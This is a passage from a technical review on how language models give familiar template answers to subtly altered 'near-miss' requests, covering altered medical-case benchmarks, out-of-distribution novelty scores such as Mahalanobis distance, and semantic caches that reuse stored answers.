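5. Each candidate *d* gets the score *S(d)* = *w*ₘ × matches − *w*꜀ × conflicts − *w*ₛ × missing findings, where the *w* terms are adjustable weights.
6. The model makes the final choice from its first impressions, the scored graph and similar solved cases. Its instructions rank a finding that separates diseases above one that merely fits.

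The stored graphs and solved cases come from a training stage with 853 cases. When the system got one wrong, GPT-5 gave it up to three rounds of corrective feedback, and the system kept the reasoning that led to a correct diagnosis.

| System | Baseline accuracy (%) | Both right (%) | Trap rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B alone | 40.3 | 11.9 | 43.5 |
| With the evidence check | 55.5 | 19.9 | 38.3 |
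| With the evidence check and training stage | 69.5 | 24.2 | 33.8 |

ECR-Agent raised both baseline and robust accuracy, so it did not simply treat more ordinary cases as exceptions. But most of the gain in pairs with both diagnoses right comes from better accuracy on the ordinary cases. After a correct original diagnosis, Qwen3-32B alone gets the altered case right 29% of the time, compared with 35% for the full system. If that rate had stayed at 29%, the higher baseline accuracy would still have raised the "both right" score to about 20%.

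The training stage doesn't seem to help the system diagnose more altered cases correctly. With the evidence check alone, the system already gets 36% of altered cases right when it has diagnosed the original correctly. Training lowers the trap rate by 4.6 percentage points but doesn't raise that share, so the system more often gives a third diagnosis that is also wrong. The comparison with other models is also slightly uneven, because they had no training cases from the same dataset and no literature search.

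ECR-Agent correctly diagnosed the young man with the previous clot, but its reasoning was poor. It treated the clot as ruling out a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), when a previous clot only makes an embolism more likely. It also counted the lack of a scan against pneumothorax, although the case mentions no scans at all. Its evidence table still counted the patient's personal history in favor of pneumothorax, although the edit had removed that history.

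### Pairs written by clinicians

*MamaBench* (Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues, 2026) used 217 clinician-written pairs of cases about pregnancy and child health. The newer models it tested did much better. After diagnosing the original case correctly, GPT-5.4 failed the altered case 25.6% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 25.8%, and GLM-5, the weakest model, 50.4%. In this test, models with higher baseline accuracy generally failed less often.

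Adewuyi and colleagues also call this figure a bias trap rate, but they count any wrong answer on the altered case, including one that names a third disease. By that count, GPT-5's rate in MedEinst is 71%, not 52%. The cases and models differ too, so the gap between the studies doesn't measure how much models have improved.

The wider definition also makes it hard to tell fixation from ordinary difficulty. Adewuyi and colleagues give full counts for GPT-4o with reference material from a simple search. The model got the original case right in 155 pairs and failed the altered case in 61 of those (39%). It got the original wrong in the other 62 pairs and failed the altered case in 26 of those (42%). If the old diagnosis were drawing the model away from the right one, the model should have failed more often when it had got the original right, but it didn't. Some of the 61 failures may still be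 repeats of the old diagnosis, but the failure rate alone isn't enough to tell.

A language model also graded the answers in this study. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, found such grading unstable, which is another reason to be cautious about small differences.

### Exam questions and ethics cases

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduces mARC-QA, a set of 100 multiple-choice questions in which a familiar cue points to the wrong answer. In one question, the patient takes a blood thinner, which usually suggests a brain bleed, but has no brain, so a bleed there is impossible. Other questions put a test result near the usual cutoff for treatment, then add context that makes the cutoff inapplicable.

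Five physicians averaged 66%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%. These scores are old, since the models date from 2024 or, for DeepSeek-R1, around the turn of 2025. Most of the physicians were wrong on the same 20 of the 100 questions, and DeepSeek-R1 was reliably right on nine of those 20.

The questions have no familiar versions to compare with, so a wrong answer could come from fixation, missing knowledge or confusion about an odd scenario. Kim and colleagues tried to limit the effect of missing knowledge by requiring only what is taught early in medical training. They acknowledge that they haven't formally shown that the questions measure the Einstellung effect. Also, 53 of the questions offer the option of seeking more information. Where that is the right choice, the question is about missing information and isn't a near miss.

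The clearest medical examples of the template answer come from ethics. *Pitfalls of Large Language Models in Medical Ethics Reasoning* (Soffer, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) altered well-known cases, and Mount Sinai, the research team's institution, described two of them in its announcement. One is a puzzle about a surgeon who can't operate on an injured boy because the boy is the surgeon's son. The original relies on readers not realizing that the surgeon could be the boy's mother. The altered version states that the surgeon is his father, but some models still answered that the surgeon was his mother. In the other case, the parents originally refuse a blood transfusion for their child. The altered version says they have already agreed to it, but many models still recommended overriding a refusal. Difficulty probably doesn't explain these errors, since the text states the answer, but the announcement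 gives no error rates.

### From written cases to patients

A doctor who saw the young man with chest pain could examine him and order a chest X-ray and a scan for clots before choosing a diagnosis. MedEinst gives the model a fixed description and scores one final diagnosis, so a model that ranked embolism a close second would fail, even though its list might have led a doctor to order the right scan. On the other hand, a written case already includes the important findings, while with a real patient someone first has to ask about the old clot.

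MedEinst selects near ties and then alters one finding in each. No hospital sees that mix of cases, so the trap rate doesn't estimate how often a model would misdiagnose patients. Kim and colleagues likewise say their questions are unlikely to come up in practice. MedEinst has no physician scores, so it can't show whether doctors would make fewer of these errors on the same descriptions. None of these tests measures whether a doctor who reads the model's answer would catch the mistake or be misled by it.

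## Why general novelty scores rate near misses as familiar

A template answer looks like any other answer, so a separate detector that flags unusual requests before anyone relies on the reply would help. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors give each input a novelty score, but most of these scores measure the input's overall difference from familiar ones, which is very small for a near miss. The published tests use images and short texts, not near-miss requests, so their figures apply to near misses only by analogy.

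### Four common scores

A classifier might sort puzzles into river crossings, water jugs and weighings. For each puzzle, it computes a vector of numbers, called *features*, and uses them to compute one score per class. In a language model, a hidden state can serve as the feature vector.

*Maximum softmax probability* uses the class scores. If the scores are *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the softmax function gives class *k* the probability

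*p*ₖ = exp(*s*ₖ) / (exp(*s*₁) + … + exp(*s*ₙ)),

and the detector flags an input if its largest probability is low. Scores of 5, 1 and 0 give a largest probability of 0.98. The request about a farmer and a goat would probably get a result like this, because it resembles a river crossing far more than the other two classes. The probabilities have to add up to 1 across the known classes, so the classifier can't assign any probability to "none of these".

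*Cosine distance* compares the directions of two feature vectors *a* and *b*:

*d*(*a*, *b*) = 1 − (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖).

The cosine distance between two vectors is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. A detector can use a request's distance to the closest familiar example as its novelty score. Flipping the sign of one entry in a vector of 100 ones gives a distance of 0.02 from the original, while flipping half of them gives a distance of 1.

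*Mahalanobis distance* also allows for how much each feature normally varies. The detector works out the average feature vector *μ*ₖ of each class and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary within classes and which ones vary together. The squared distance of an input *z* from class *k* is

MDₖ(*z*) = (*z* − *μ*ₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*ₖ),

and the novelty score is the value for the nearest class. When the features are uncorrelated, this is the sum of the squared deviations from the class average, each divided by that feature's variance.

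Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found that this distance often fails on novel inputs that resemble the familiar ones. They proposed *relative Mahalanobis distance*:

RMDₖ(*z*) = MDₖ(*z*) − MD₀(*z*).

Here MD₀ is the squared distance to a background distribution, a single normal distribution fitted to all the training data regardless of class. The novelty score is again the smallest value over the classes.

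### One changed feature among a hundred

An overall distance can fail to detect a near miss, as an invented example shows. Familiar inputs have 100 independent features, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A near miss shifts one feature by 4 standard deviations, while a far input shifts every feature by 1 standard deviation.

The squared distance adds up the squares of all 100 features. For familiar inputs, this sum has an average of 100 and a variance of 200. If *λ* is the sum of the squared shifts, a novel input raises the average by *λ* and the variance by 4*λ*. The near miss has *λ* = 4² = 16, and the far input has *λ* = 100 × 1² = 100. If the novel and familiar scores are both roughly normal, the chance that a novel input scores higher works out to

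AUROC ≈ Φ(*λ* / √(400 + 4*λ*)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The result is Φ(0.74), or about 0.77, for the near miss and Φ(3.54), or above 0.999, for the far input. If the detector's threshold allows false alarms on 5% of familiar inputs, it catches about a third of the near misses and nearly all the far inputs.

A score that uses only the changed feature detects the near miss much better. The feature's values in a near miss and a familiar request differ by 4 on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of √2, so the AUROC is Φ(4/√2), or about 0.998. The sum does worse because it also includes random variation from the other 99 features.

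The AUROC falls as features are added, reaching about 0.60 with 1,000 features and the same single shift. A larger change in a single feature is easier to detect. With a shift of 10 standard deviations, *λ* would be 100 and the distance would flag the near miss as reliably as the far input.

### Subtracting the background

To show what relative Mahalanobis distance does, the example needs more than one class. Suppose that familiar inputs fall into two equally common classes that differ only in the first feature, which averages 0 in one class and −8 in the other. In the remaining 99 features, the background has the same average and variance as each class, so those terms are identical in MDₖ and MD₀ and cancel out. In the first feature, the background has an average of −4 and a variance of 17, made up of 1 within the classes and 16 between them. For inputs nearest the first class, the score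 reduces to

*x*₁² − (*x*₁ + 4)² / 17,

where *x*₁ is the value of the first feature. The table assumes that every novel input starts from the first class and that all shifts are upward.

| Detector | Near miss in first feature | Near miss in second feature | Far input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.77 | 0.77 | above 0.999 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Reader that checks one shifted feature | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.76 |

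Subtracting the background nearly solves the first case, because it removes the 99 features that carry only noise. In the second case, a shift in the second feature raises MDₖ and MD₀ by the same amount, so their difference doesn't change and the detector does no better than chance. Detection of the far input also gets worse, because 99 of its 100 shifts cancel out. The method depends on the features that separate the known classes also revealing novel inputs, but the features that separate river crossings from water jugs may not include the number of items in the boat.

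Ren and colleagues found a similar pattern in real image data. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and tested it on CIFAR-10, which has ten other classes. The novel images stood out in the 120 directions in which the features varied most, but looked ordinary in all the others. Subtracting the background raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.81. In a simulation much like the example above, where novel inputs differed only in the feature that separated the classes, the AUROC rose from 0.83 to 1.

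The gain was larger for text. On requests to a virtual assistant, using the relative distance raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.92 with BERT, an early language model. But after Ren and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on the familiar classes, the plain distance reached 0.979 and the relative one 0.976. They suggest that fine-tuning had already removed most of the features that don't separate classes. For genetic sequences, the relative distance still did better after fine-tuning, scoring 0.72 compared with 0.56 for the plain distance.

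### Near and far images

OpenOOD v1.5, a standard benchmark, groups its novel images into near-OOD and far-OOD sets. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, March 2026) reports results for InterNeg, a method based on CLIP. CLIP is a model that represents images and captions in a shared space. InterNeg compares each image with the names of the 1,000 familiar ImageNet classes and with 2,000 "negative" phrases chosen to be unlike images of those classes. The score is the familiar names' share of the total similarity. During testing, InterNeg creates extra negatives from images that it confidently classifies as novel.

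| Novel image set | Group | AUROC | Novel images accepted as familiar (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | Near | 0.802 | 70.0 |
| NINCO | Near | 0.842 | 60.9 |
| OpenImage-O | Far | 0.937 | 32.3 |
| Textures | Far | 0.967 | 18.2 |
| iNaturalist | Far | 0.997 | 0.4 |

The last column uses a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images. At that setting, InterNeg accepts most of the near-OOD images too.

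Part of this gap comes from how the benchmark was built. According to Xu and colleagues, the two groups reflect how well existing detectors performed on each set, so using the table as proof that similarity makes images hard to detect would be circular.

A novelty score can also detect near misses better than more distant inputs. *AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested maximum softmax probability on OpenOOD with ResNet-18, a small image classifier. With 200 ImageNet classes as the familiar data, the AUROC was 0.83 for near-OOD images and 0.90 for far-OOD ones. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, it was 0.80 for near and 0.78 for far, even though the far group includes handwritten digits. InterNeg scored 0.85 for near and 0.96 for far on the same CIFAR-100 comparison, so the reversal comes partly from the detector.

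Near-OOD results also depend heavily on the network that supplies the features. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, report that plain Mahalanobis distance accepted 58.2% of NINCO images as familiar with one network and 31.3% with another, at the same 95% threshold. The first network was the better ImageNet classifier. Müller and Hein traced its poor result to large variations in the length of its feature vectors, because longer vectors tended to produce larger distances whether or not the image was novel. This also helps explain why the distance can accept a solid black image, which tends to produce a short vector.

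To address this, Müller and Hein scale every vector to length 1 before computing the distance. Their best reported result for NINCO accepts 18.4% of novel images, about the same as InterNeg's rate for Textures. The comparison is uneven because InterNeg doesn't train on the familiar classes, and a network's pretraining images may include some of the supposedly novel ones. Still, the result suggests that a distance can separate many near-OOD images when the features suit it.

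### Near and far text

*How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023), an early test on large language models, found a similar gap. It used the vector for the last token of each text, taken from Meta's original LLaMA models, with 7 to 65 billion parameters. In one far-OOD test, film-review sentences were familiar and text from other tasks, such as trivia questions, was novel. The near-OOD tests split banking requests and travel requests by type and treated half of the types in each domain as familiar. For example, requests for a transfer might be familiar and requests for an account balance novel.

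The table gives the AUROC of cosine distance without fine-tuning.

| LLaMA size (parameters) | Film reviews vs other text (far) | Banking requests (near) | Travel requests (near) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.990 | 0.891 | 0.887 |
| 13 billion | 0.990 | 0.903 | 0.922 |
| 30 billion | 0.991 | 0.910 | 0.928 |
| 65 billion | 0.990 | 0.956 | 0.976 |

The far-OOD score was nearly perfect at every size, while the near-OOD scores improved as the models grew. Fine-tuning the smallest model on the familiar request types raised its near-OOD scores to 0.964 and 0.978. These models are old, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current models, but even then the gap could be narrowed. An AUROC can also overstate how well a detector works in use. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar banking requests, the 65-billion-parameter model still accepted 20% of the novel ones, and the smallest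 model accepted 59%.

Liu and colleagues think cosine distance worked well because LLaMA's vectors point in varied directions. In RoBERTa, an older language model, the average cosine similarity between two sentences was above 0.999, so the angle between their vectors could barely distinguish them. For LLaMA it was about 0.5. Maximum softmax probability did much worse without fine-tuning, with scores of 0.72 on banking requests and 0.58 on travel requests for the smallest model. This method used the probability of the first token of each class name, and a model without fine-tuning often has trouble producing those names.

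One error that remained after fine-tuning looks much like a near miss. When questions about a bank balance were familiar, LLaMA mistook "what is the balance on my bills" for one of them. The last word is almost the only part of that question that doesn't fit the familiar type.

### The wrong-question argument

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that refining these scores won't solve the problem. Distance scores measure how far an input's features are from familiar ones, and maximum softmax probability measures how strongly the classifier favors one known class. Neither directly measures whether the input comes from a different distribution. The scores often give the right answer anyway, which explains the good benchmark results, but they can also be wrong.

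A distance-based score can fail because the classifier never learned the relevant feature. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537. Training had not rewarded the network for telling cats from dogs. A puzzle classifier could likewise learn to recognize a farmer, a boat and a river without learning to check the cargo.

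A distance can also fail when the relevant features are present, because the detector has no way to select them. Li and colleagues tested this by using the novel images to choose the most useful directions for Mahalanobis distance. This raised the AUROC by an average of more than 10 percentage points across four networks. But for at least one network, the directions that worked best for detecting one set of novel images made the detector worse on other sets. Similarly, in the 100-feature example, checking only the first feature works very well if that feature changes but is useless if the second changes instead. Relative Mahalanobis distance gave little or no improvement outside the ResNet family, since it is also computed only from familiar data.

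Classifier uncertainty is an unreliable sign of novelty. A familiar photograph that contains several objects can leave the classifier unsure which label to choose, and uncertainty scores separated such photographs from novel images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The classifier was also as confident about pictures of striped textures, which were novel, as it was about familiar images.

Li and colleagues found similar failures in text. They used a version of the language model BART trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Uncertainty-score thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar examples also accepted more than 95% of examples from another dataset, SNLI, and more than 92% from a third, QNLI. The SNLI result is weak evidence of a fault because SNLI poses the same task with the same three labels, so users may want a model to treat it as familiar.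 QNLI is a better test because it poses a different task, judging whether a passage contains the answer to a question.

Another approach is to model the familiar data directly and flag inputs that are improbable under that model. The difficulty is that a detector needs to know how probable an input is among novel inputs compared with familiar ones:

*p*(*x* | novel) / *p*(*x* | familiar).

A model of the familiar data supplies only the denominator of this ratio. Li and colleagues illustrate this with familiar values from a normal distribution centered on 0 and novel values from one centered on 2, both with a variance of 1. A detector based on a perfect model of the familiar values flags anything far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A detector that flags only high values reaches 0.92, but its designer has to know that novel values tend to be high.

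Relative Mahalanobis distance can be read as using a background distribution in place of the missing distribution of novel inputs. This works when novel inputs vary along the same directions as the known classes. But the background consists of familiar inputs, so it contains no information about what an altered detail would look like.

Li and colleagues also reject several other remedies, including adding a "novel" class and training on examples of it. A network that learned this class from images of cups and skyscrapers recognized bottles and cans as novel but failed on hamsters and mice, which were more like its familiar class of porcupines. Another remedy, training a network to be unsure about novel images, cut its accuracy on familiar objects in altered images by more than 10%. A near-miss detector that reacts to every change will similarly raise false alarms over harmless ones.

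The paper's strongest claim, that some of the error is irreducible, goes beyond its evidence. To estimate the best possible performance, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on both familiar and novel features, and assumed that no feature-based method could separate what it couldn't. Even with the largest network they tested, this classifier's AUROC stayed below 0.95 on a difficult set of novel images. But a nonlinear classifier might do better on the same features, and earlier layers might contain information that the final features lack.

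Müller and Hein's results also show that distance scores could improve without access to novel images. This doesn't refute the argument, since suitable features can make distance a better stand-in for novelty without making the two the same. Li and colleagues accept that pretraining on many classes generally helps. Their narrower point, that familiar examples alone don't show which differences matter, is well supported and is the one that applies to near misses.

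### When nothing in the request is new

In these benchmarks, a near-OOD input usually belongs to a new class. NINCO, for example, contains no ImageNet classes, so any ImageNet label for a NINCO image is wrong. A near-miss request, however, may contain nothing new. The altered cowboy riddle is a simple question about days of the week, and a request about a farmer, a goat and a boat is arguably more ordinary than the puzzle with the wolf and the cabbage.

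A detector that rates such a request as familiar is therefore correct about the text. The error lies in giving that text the famous puzzle's answer. To catch this error, a detector would have to compare the request with the template and determine whether the difference changes the answer. The four scores compare an input only with classes or with familiar examples in general, and contain no information about which answer goes with which version.

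Harmless rewordings, such as the river puzzle with a fox, a goose and corn, can score as novel even though the task is the same. In the 100-feature example, suppose that a rewording shifts 20 features by 1 standard deviation each. Its *λ* is 20, compared with 16 for the near miss, so it would get the higher novelty score about 57% of the time. At any threshold, the distance would flag a larger share of these rewordings than of the near misses. Lowering the threshold would catch more near misses but also cause even more false alarms.

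A low novelty score also doesn't mean that the model failed to register the altered detail. The distance in the example reaches only 0.77 on inputs that can be separated almost perfectly using the right feature. Similarly, a language model's hidden states could clearly encode the farmer's single goat while staying close overall to those for the wolf puzzle, and a probe trained on that detail might still detect it.

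## Detectors that are trained on near misses or given the familiar version

A detector can learn from labelled near misses which differences matter, or it can compare a request with the familiar version. In tests on images, trained detectors do very well on the kinds of novel input they have seen but lose much of that advantage on other kinds. Commercial semantic caches already use comparison, reusing a stored answer when a new prompt closely resembles an old one. Near misses cause these caches to return wrong answers even at similarity thresholds as high as 0.99.

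### A detector that scored below chance

An AUROC well below 0.5 means that a detector rates novel inputs as more familiar than the familiar ones. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) traces one such result to a mistake in the test. The detector switches off random sets of a model's attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) 25 times and uses 77 numbers to record how the model's representation of a document changes. It then computes a Mahalanobis distance from those numbers. Its AUROC was 0.326 when memos were the novel class in a collection of business documents. But a *supervised reader*, a linear classifier that gets labels for both groups, separated memos from the rest perfectly using the same 77 numbers.

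The model had learned to classify memos during training, and the detector's familiar examples included them, so they weren't novel. The detector correctly rated memos as familiar, which counted as failure in the test. When Balachandran retrained the model without memos, the AUROC rose to 0.911. Without retraining, the AUROC was 0.936 when the novel class was advertisements, which the model had never seen.

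This contradiction suggests a test for such leaks. A split is suspect if a supervised reader scores at least 0.95 while the best detector fitted only on familiar data scores below 0.65. Balachandran tried this on 52 image settings, 20 with a deliberate leak. The test flagged 18 of the 20 leaks and one of the 32 clean settings. A more reliable check is to refit the detector without the suspect class. Refitting raised the best AUROC from 0.25–0.78 to at least 0.81, and the refitted settings triggered no false flags. On the original memo leak, though, the test worked clearly only with the 77 numbers. With the model's ordinary features, it flagged the leak in two of five runs.

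An audit of 24 standard pairs of familiar and novel image sets then flagged one pair, a CIFAR-100 network with CIFAR-10 as the novel set. That pair is simply hard and has no leak. The audit is weak evidence about published results, because Balachandran fitted every detector correctly and so couldn't have found a fitting mistake in someone else's work. Half of the 24 pairs, including the flagged one, had already appeared among the 52 settings.

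### What labels add

With the leak fixed, Balachandran compared the two kinds of detector in 19 clean settings with documents, text and images. The supervised reader scored between 0.87 and 1.00. The table shows six of the settings.

| Novel inputs | Best detector without labels | Supervised reader |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (familiar: CIFAR-10 photos) | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Memos | 0.937 | 0.985 |
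| Résumés | 0.888 | 0.992 |
| Scientific documents | 0.862 | 0.959 |
| Posts about Mac hardware | 0.595 | 0.882 |
| News articles, with random noise in place of switched-off heads | 0.940 | 0.918 |

The paper's title overstates this result. Most of the gaps on near-OOD inputs are between 0.02 and 0.10, and only the Mac posts are nearly undetectable without labels. In the last row, a plain Mahalanobis distance on the model's ordinary features beat the supervised reader, which used only the 77 numbers.

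Balachandran gives two explanations for the gap. The first is close to Li and colleagues' argument: familiar data alone can't show in which direction novel inputs lie, whereas labels can. The second explanation is specific to Mahalanobis distance. Suppose that novel inputs differ from familiar ones by an average shift Δ, that a share *s*ᵢ of its squared length lies along direction *i*, and that familiar inputs have variance *λ*ᵢ in that direction. The squared distance between the two averages is then

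‖Δ‖² × (*s*₁/*λ*₁ + *s*₂/*λ*₂ + …),

so directions with little variance get the most weight. In the four settings where Balachandran measured this, 86% to 94% of the shift lay in the tenth of directions with the most variance. The tenth with the least variance held at most 0.5% of the shift but supplied 9% to 27% of the distance. Weighting the directions more equally raised the AUROC in most settings, by up to 0.08, and lowered it in a few.

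With an independent measure of closeness, the gap showed almost no tendency to widen as novel inputs got closer to familiar ones (correlation −0.035). An earlier version of the paper reported a correlation of −0.79, which would have made labels especially valuable for near misses. Balachandran retracted that claim because the earlier measure of closeness was itself a detector's score.

### Recognizing the dataset instead of the novelty

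A supervised reader needs labelled novel inputs, but it will later be given kinds that nobody labelled. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured this effect on image detectors. They first followed the usual practice of training each detector on half of a novel image set and testing it on the other half. Then they trained it on the benchmark's other novel sets instead and tested it on the same images. The table gives average AUROCs over 11 ImageNet networks and 6 CIFAR-100 networks.

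| Detector | ImageNet, same set | ImageNet, unseen set | CIFAR-100, same set | CIFAR-100, unseen set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on novel images | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| Linear, 13 summary scores | 0.921 | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.804 |
| Linear, all features | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the linear detector with all features missed 5% of novel ImageNet images from a set it had trained on and 35% from an unseen set. The untrained score missed 42%, so training still helped. On CIFAR-100, the trained detector missed 26% of novel images from a set it had trained on and 80% from an unseen set, which was worse than the 73% missed by the untrained score.

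The loss depended on whether the detector could identify which familiar class an image was close to. Lee and Kang gave one detector the image's distance to every class in a fixed order, and another the same distances sorted by size. On unseen ImageNet sets, the loss was 0.083 with the fixed order and 0.031 with sorting. On CIFAR-100, the losses were 0.168 and 0.068. The images in one novel set tend to fall near particular classes, so a detector that can identify the classes can learn to recognize that set. Sorting removes this shortcut but also some useful information, and the unsorted version still did slightly better overall on unseen ImageNet sets. Ordinary overfitting doesn't explain the loss, since varying the number of parameters from 13 to about 540,000 with the same 13 inputs only changed the AUROC on unseen sets from 0.902 to 0.898.

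For a linear detector, the loss has a simple form. If Δ is the average shift from familiar inputs to the new kind, and *θ* is the angle between Δ and the average shift of the kinds used in training, then

loss in separation = ‖Δ‖ (1 − cos *θ*).

Separation here is the distance between the two groups' average scores, in standard deviations. A detector keeps all of its separation if the new kind shifts the features in the same direction as the old ones. It loses half if the directions differ by 60 degrees, and all of it if they differ by 90 degrees. Across 274 comparisons on ImageNet, the predicted and measured losses had a rank correlation of 0.973.

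Neither paper tested near-miss requests, but the formula suggests that a detector trained only on examples with changed numbers will catch a missing wolf only to the extent that both changes move the hidden states in a similar direction. The detector might also learn the habits of whoever wrote its examples. Malek and colleagues' writers added clarifying sentences to some of their altered puzzles, so a detector trained on those puzzles could score well by spotting clarifications. A fair test would hold out whole kinds of alteration and whole sources, not just individual items. More variety in training should help. In Lee and Kang's CIFAR-100 test, the detector that was given the classes scored 0.670 on an unseen set after training on one other set and 0.761 after training on five, and the score was still rising.

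### Comparing a request with its template

The alternative is to give the detector the familiar version. This takes a store of templates with their answers, and three steps:

1. Retrieve the stored request closest to the new one.
2. Align the two texts and list the differences. For the farmer and his goat, the river and the boat match, which leaves the missing wolf, the missing cabbage and the missing eating rules.
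3. Judge whether those differences change the answer.

A novelty score treats high similarity as evidence that a request is familiar, whereas this method uses similarity only to choose which familiar task to compare with the request. It can find a difference without labelled near misses, but it may need them to learn which differences matter.

Semantic caches run a shortened version of this procedure at large scale. Companies put them in front of language models to save time and money. The cache converts each prompt into a vector, called an embedding, and finds the most similar stored prompt. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the cache returns the stored answer without sending the new prompt to the model. Someone who asks "What is the capital of Canada?" can get the answer stored for "Which city is Canada's capital?". The usual design stops after retrieval and uses the similarity score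 in place of the other two steps.

Comparing embeddings against a fixed similarity threshold works badly for near misses. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) points out that an added constraint changes the required answer while barely changing the embedding. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) tested an extreme case, prompts with the same structure but different details, such as the item to buy. GPTCache, a widely used cache with a fixed threshold, was wrong every time it reused an answer.

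### Thresholds and error rates

In more typical traffic, most reuse is correct, but no single similarity threshold is safe in every case. Schroeder, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *vCache*, examined 45,000 classification prompts and found that correct and incorrect matches had heavily overlapping similarity scores, and that the best threshold varied a lot from one stored prompt to another.

Their system, vCache, therefore learns a separate rule for each stored prompt. Whenever it sends a similar prompt to the model, it checks whether the fresh answer matches the stored one, which gives it a labelled example. From these labels it estimates the probability *p* that reuse would be correct at a given similarity. The operator sets a maximum error rate *δ*. If the cache calls the model with probability *τ*, and every fresh answer counts as correct, the overall chance of a correct answer is *τ*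 + (1 − *τ*)*p*. Keeping this at or above 1 − *δ* requires

*τ* ≥ 1 − *δ* / (1 − *p*).

With a 1% limit and *p* = 0.95, the cache must call the model 80% of the time. Once *p* reaches 0.99, it can always reuse the answer. vCache uses a pessimistic estimate of *p* because it often has only a few labels.

*Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (Cui, Ma and Tang, 2026) compared several caches on five query streams, each with limits of 0.5%, 1% and 2%, for a total of 15 tests. The reuse figures below are for the 1% limit.

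| Rule for reuse | Chat prompts reused (%) | Search queries reused (%) | Tests within the limit | Worst error as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of at least 0.97 | 65.6 | 23.2 | 9 of 15 | 10.3 |
| Similarity of at least 0.98 | 51.5 | 17.0 | 9 of 15 | 8.0 |
| Similarity of at least 0.99 | 32.3 | 8.6 | 10 of 15 | 5.2 |
| Threshold set on the first 10% of the stream | 3.6 | 5.4 | 12 of 15 | 18.0 |
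| vCache | 16.4 | 3.5 | 14 of 15 | 1.4 |
| Surplus | 25.5 | 6.9 | 15 of 15 | 0.8 |

A fixed threshold makes the same errors whatever the error limit, so it exceeds the limit by the largest multiple in the tests with a 0.5% limit. At worst, then, the three fixed thresholds gave wrong answers to about 5.2%, 4.0% and 2.6% of all queries. Surplus, Cui and colleagues' own system, pools labels across groups of paraphrases. To check for errors, it sends the model a random share of the prompts it could have answered itself.

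These error rates are calculated over all queries, so they understate how often a reused answer is wrong. At a 1% limit, vCache reused answers for only 3.5% of search queries, so up to 29% of the reused answers could have been wrong without exceeding the limit. The actual share was lower, since vCache's error rate was between 12% and 55% of the limit on the three streams in random order.

A more serious problem for near misses is that "correct" here means that the stored answer agrees with what the model would have said, so a detector trained on these labels can't learn to find a difference that the model misses. Suppose a cache holds the wolf puzzle with its seven crossings, and someone asks about the farmer and the goat. If the model also answers seven crossings, the cache records a correct match and becomes more likely to reuse the answer. *Many Steps into One* (2026) built a cache in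 the style of vCache and found that 62% to 92% of its reused answers were wrong when checked against reference answers, because the model itself was usually wrong on those tasks.

### Checking the parts that matter

Some caches add an explicit comparison after retrieval. *Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* (2026) describes one for questions about business data. It reuses an answer only if separate checks on details such as the region, the time period and the kind of question all pass. In a test with 200 queries, it reused 47 of the 54 answers it should have and none of the 146 it shouldn't have. Embedding similarity alone would have accepted all 146. Zero errors in 146 cases is compatible with a true error rate of about 2%, and the system's developers knew which details mattered in their data.

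Another cache uses a language model to translate each request into a standard form, then compares the forms. According to *Semantic Caching for OLAP via LLM-Based Query Canonicalization (Extended Version)* (2026), it made no wrong matches on 1,395 controlled queries, but the model produced the right form for only 44% of 63 deliberately ambiguous queries. Safety checks cut the number of wrong forms from 30 to 9 but rejected 54% of the ambiguous queries. If the model overlooks an altered detail while translating, it will produce the familiar form, and the comparison will find no difference.

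A language model could also compare the two full prompts, which wouldn't require a list of details. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) notes that this adds a model call to many requests, which removes much of the benefit of caching. That objection matters less for a detector meant to prevent errors. False alarms are harder to count in either case. *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching* (2026) explains that a cache's logs don't show whether it rejected a valid match, because finding out could mean checking the query against every stored entry.

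### When the detail is of a new kind

The main advantage of comparison over a trained detector is that aligning two texts reveals new kinds of difference as easily as known ones. The hard part is then judging which differences matter. A fixed list of checks can miss a condition its designers didn't anticipate, such as "excluding returned orders". A strict rule that treats every unlisted difference as important would catch that condition, but would also raise a false alarm over the fox, the goose and the corn.

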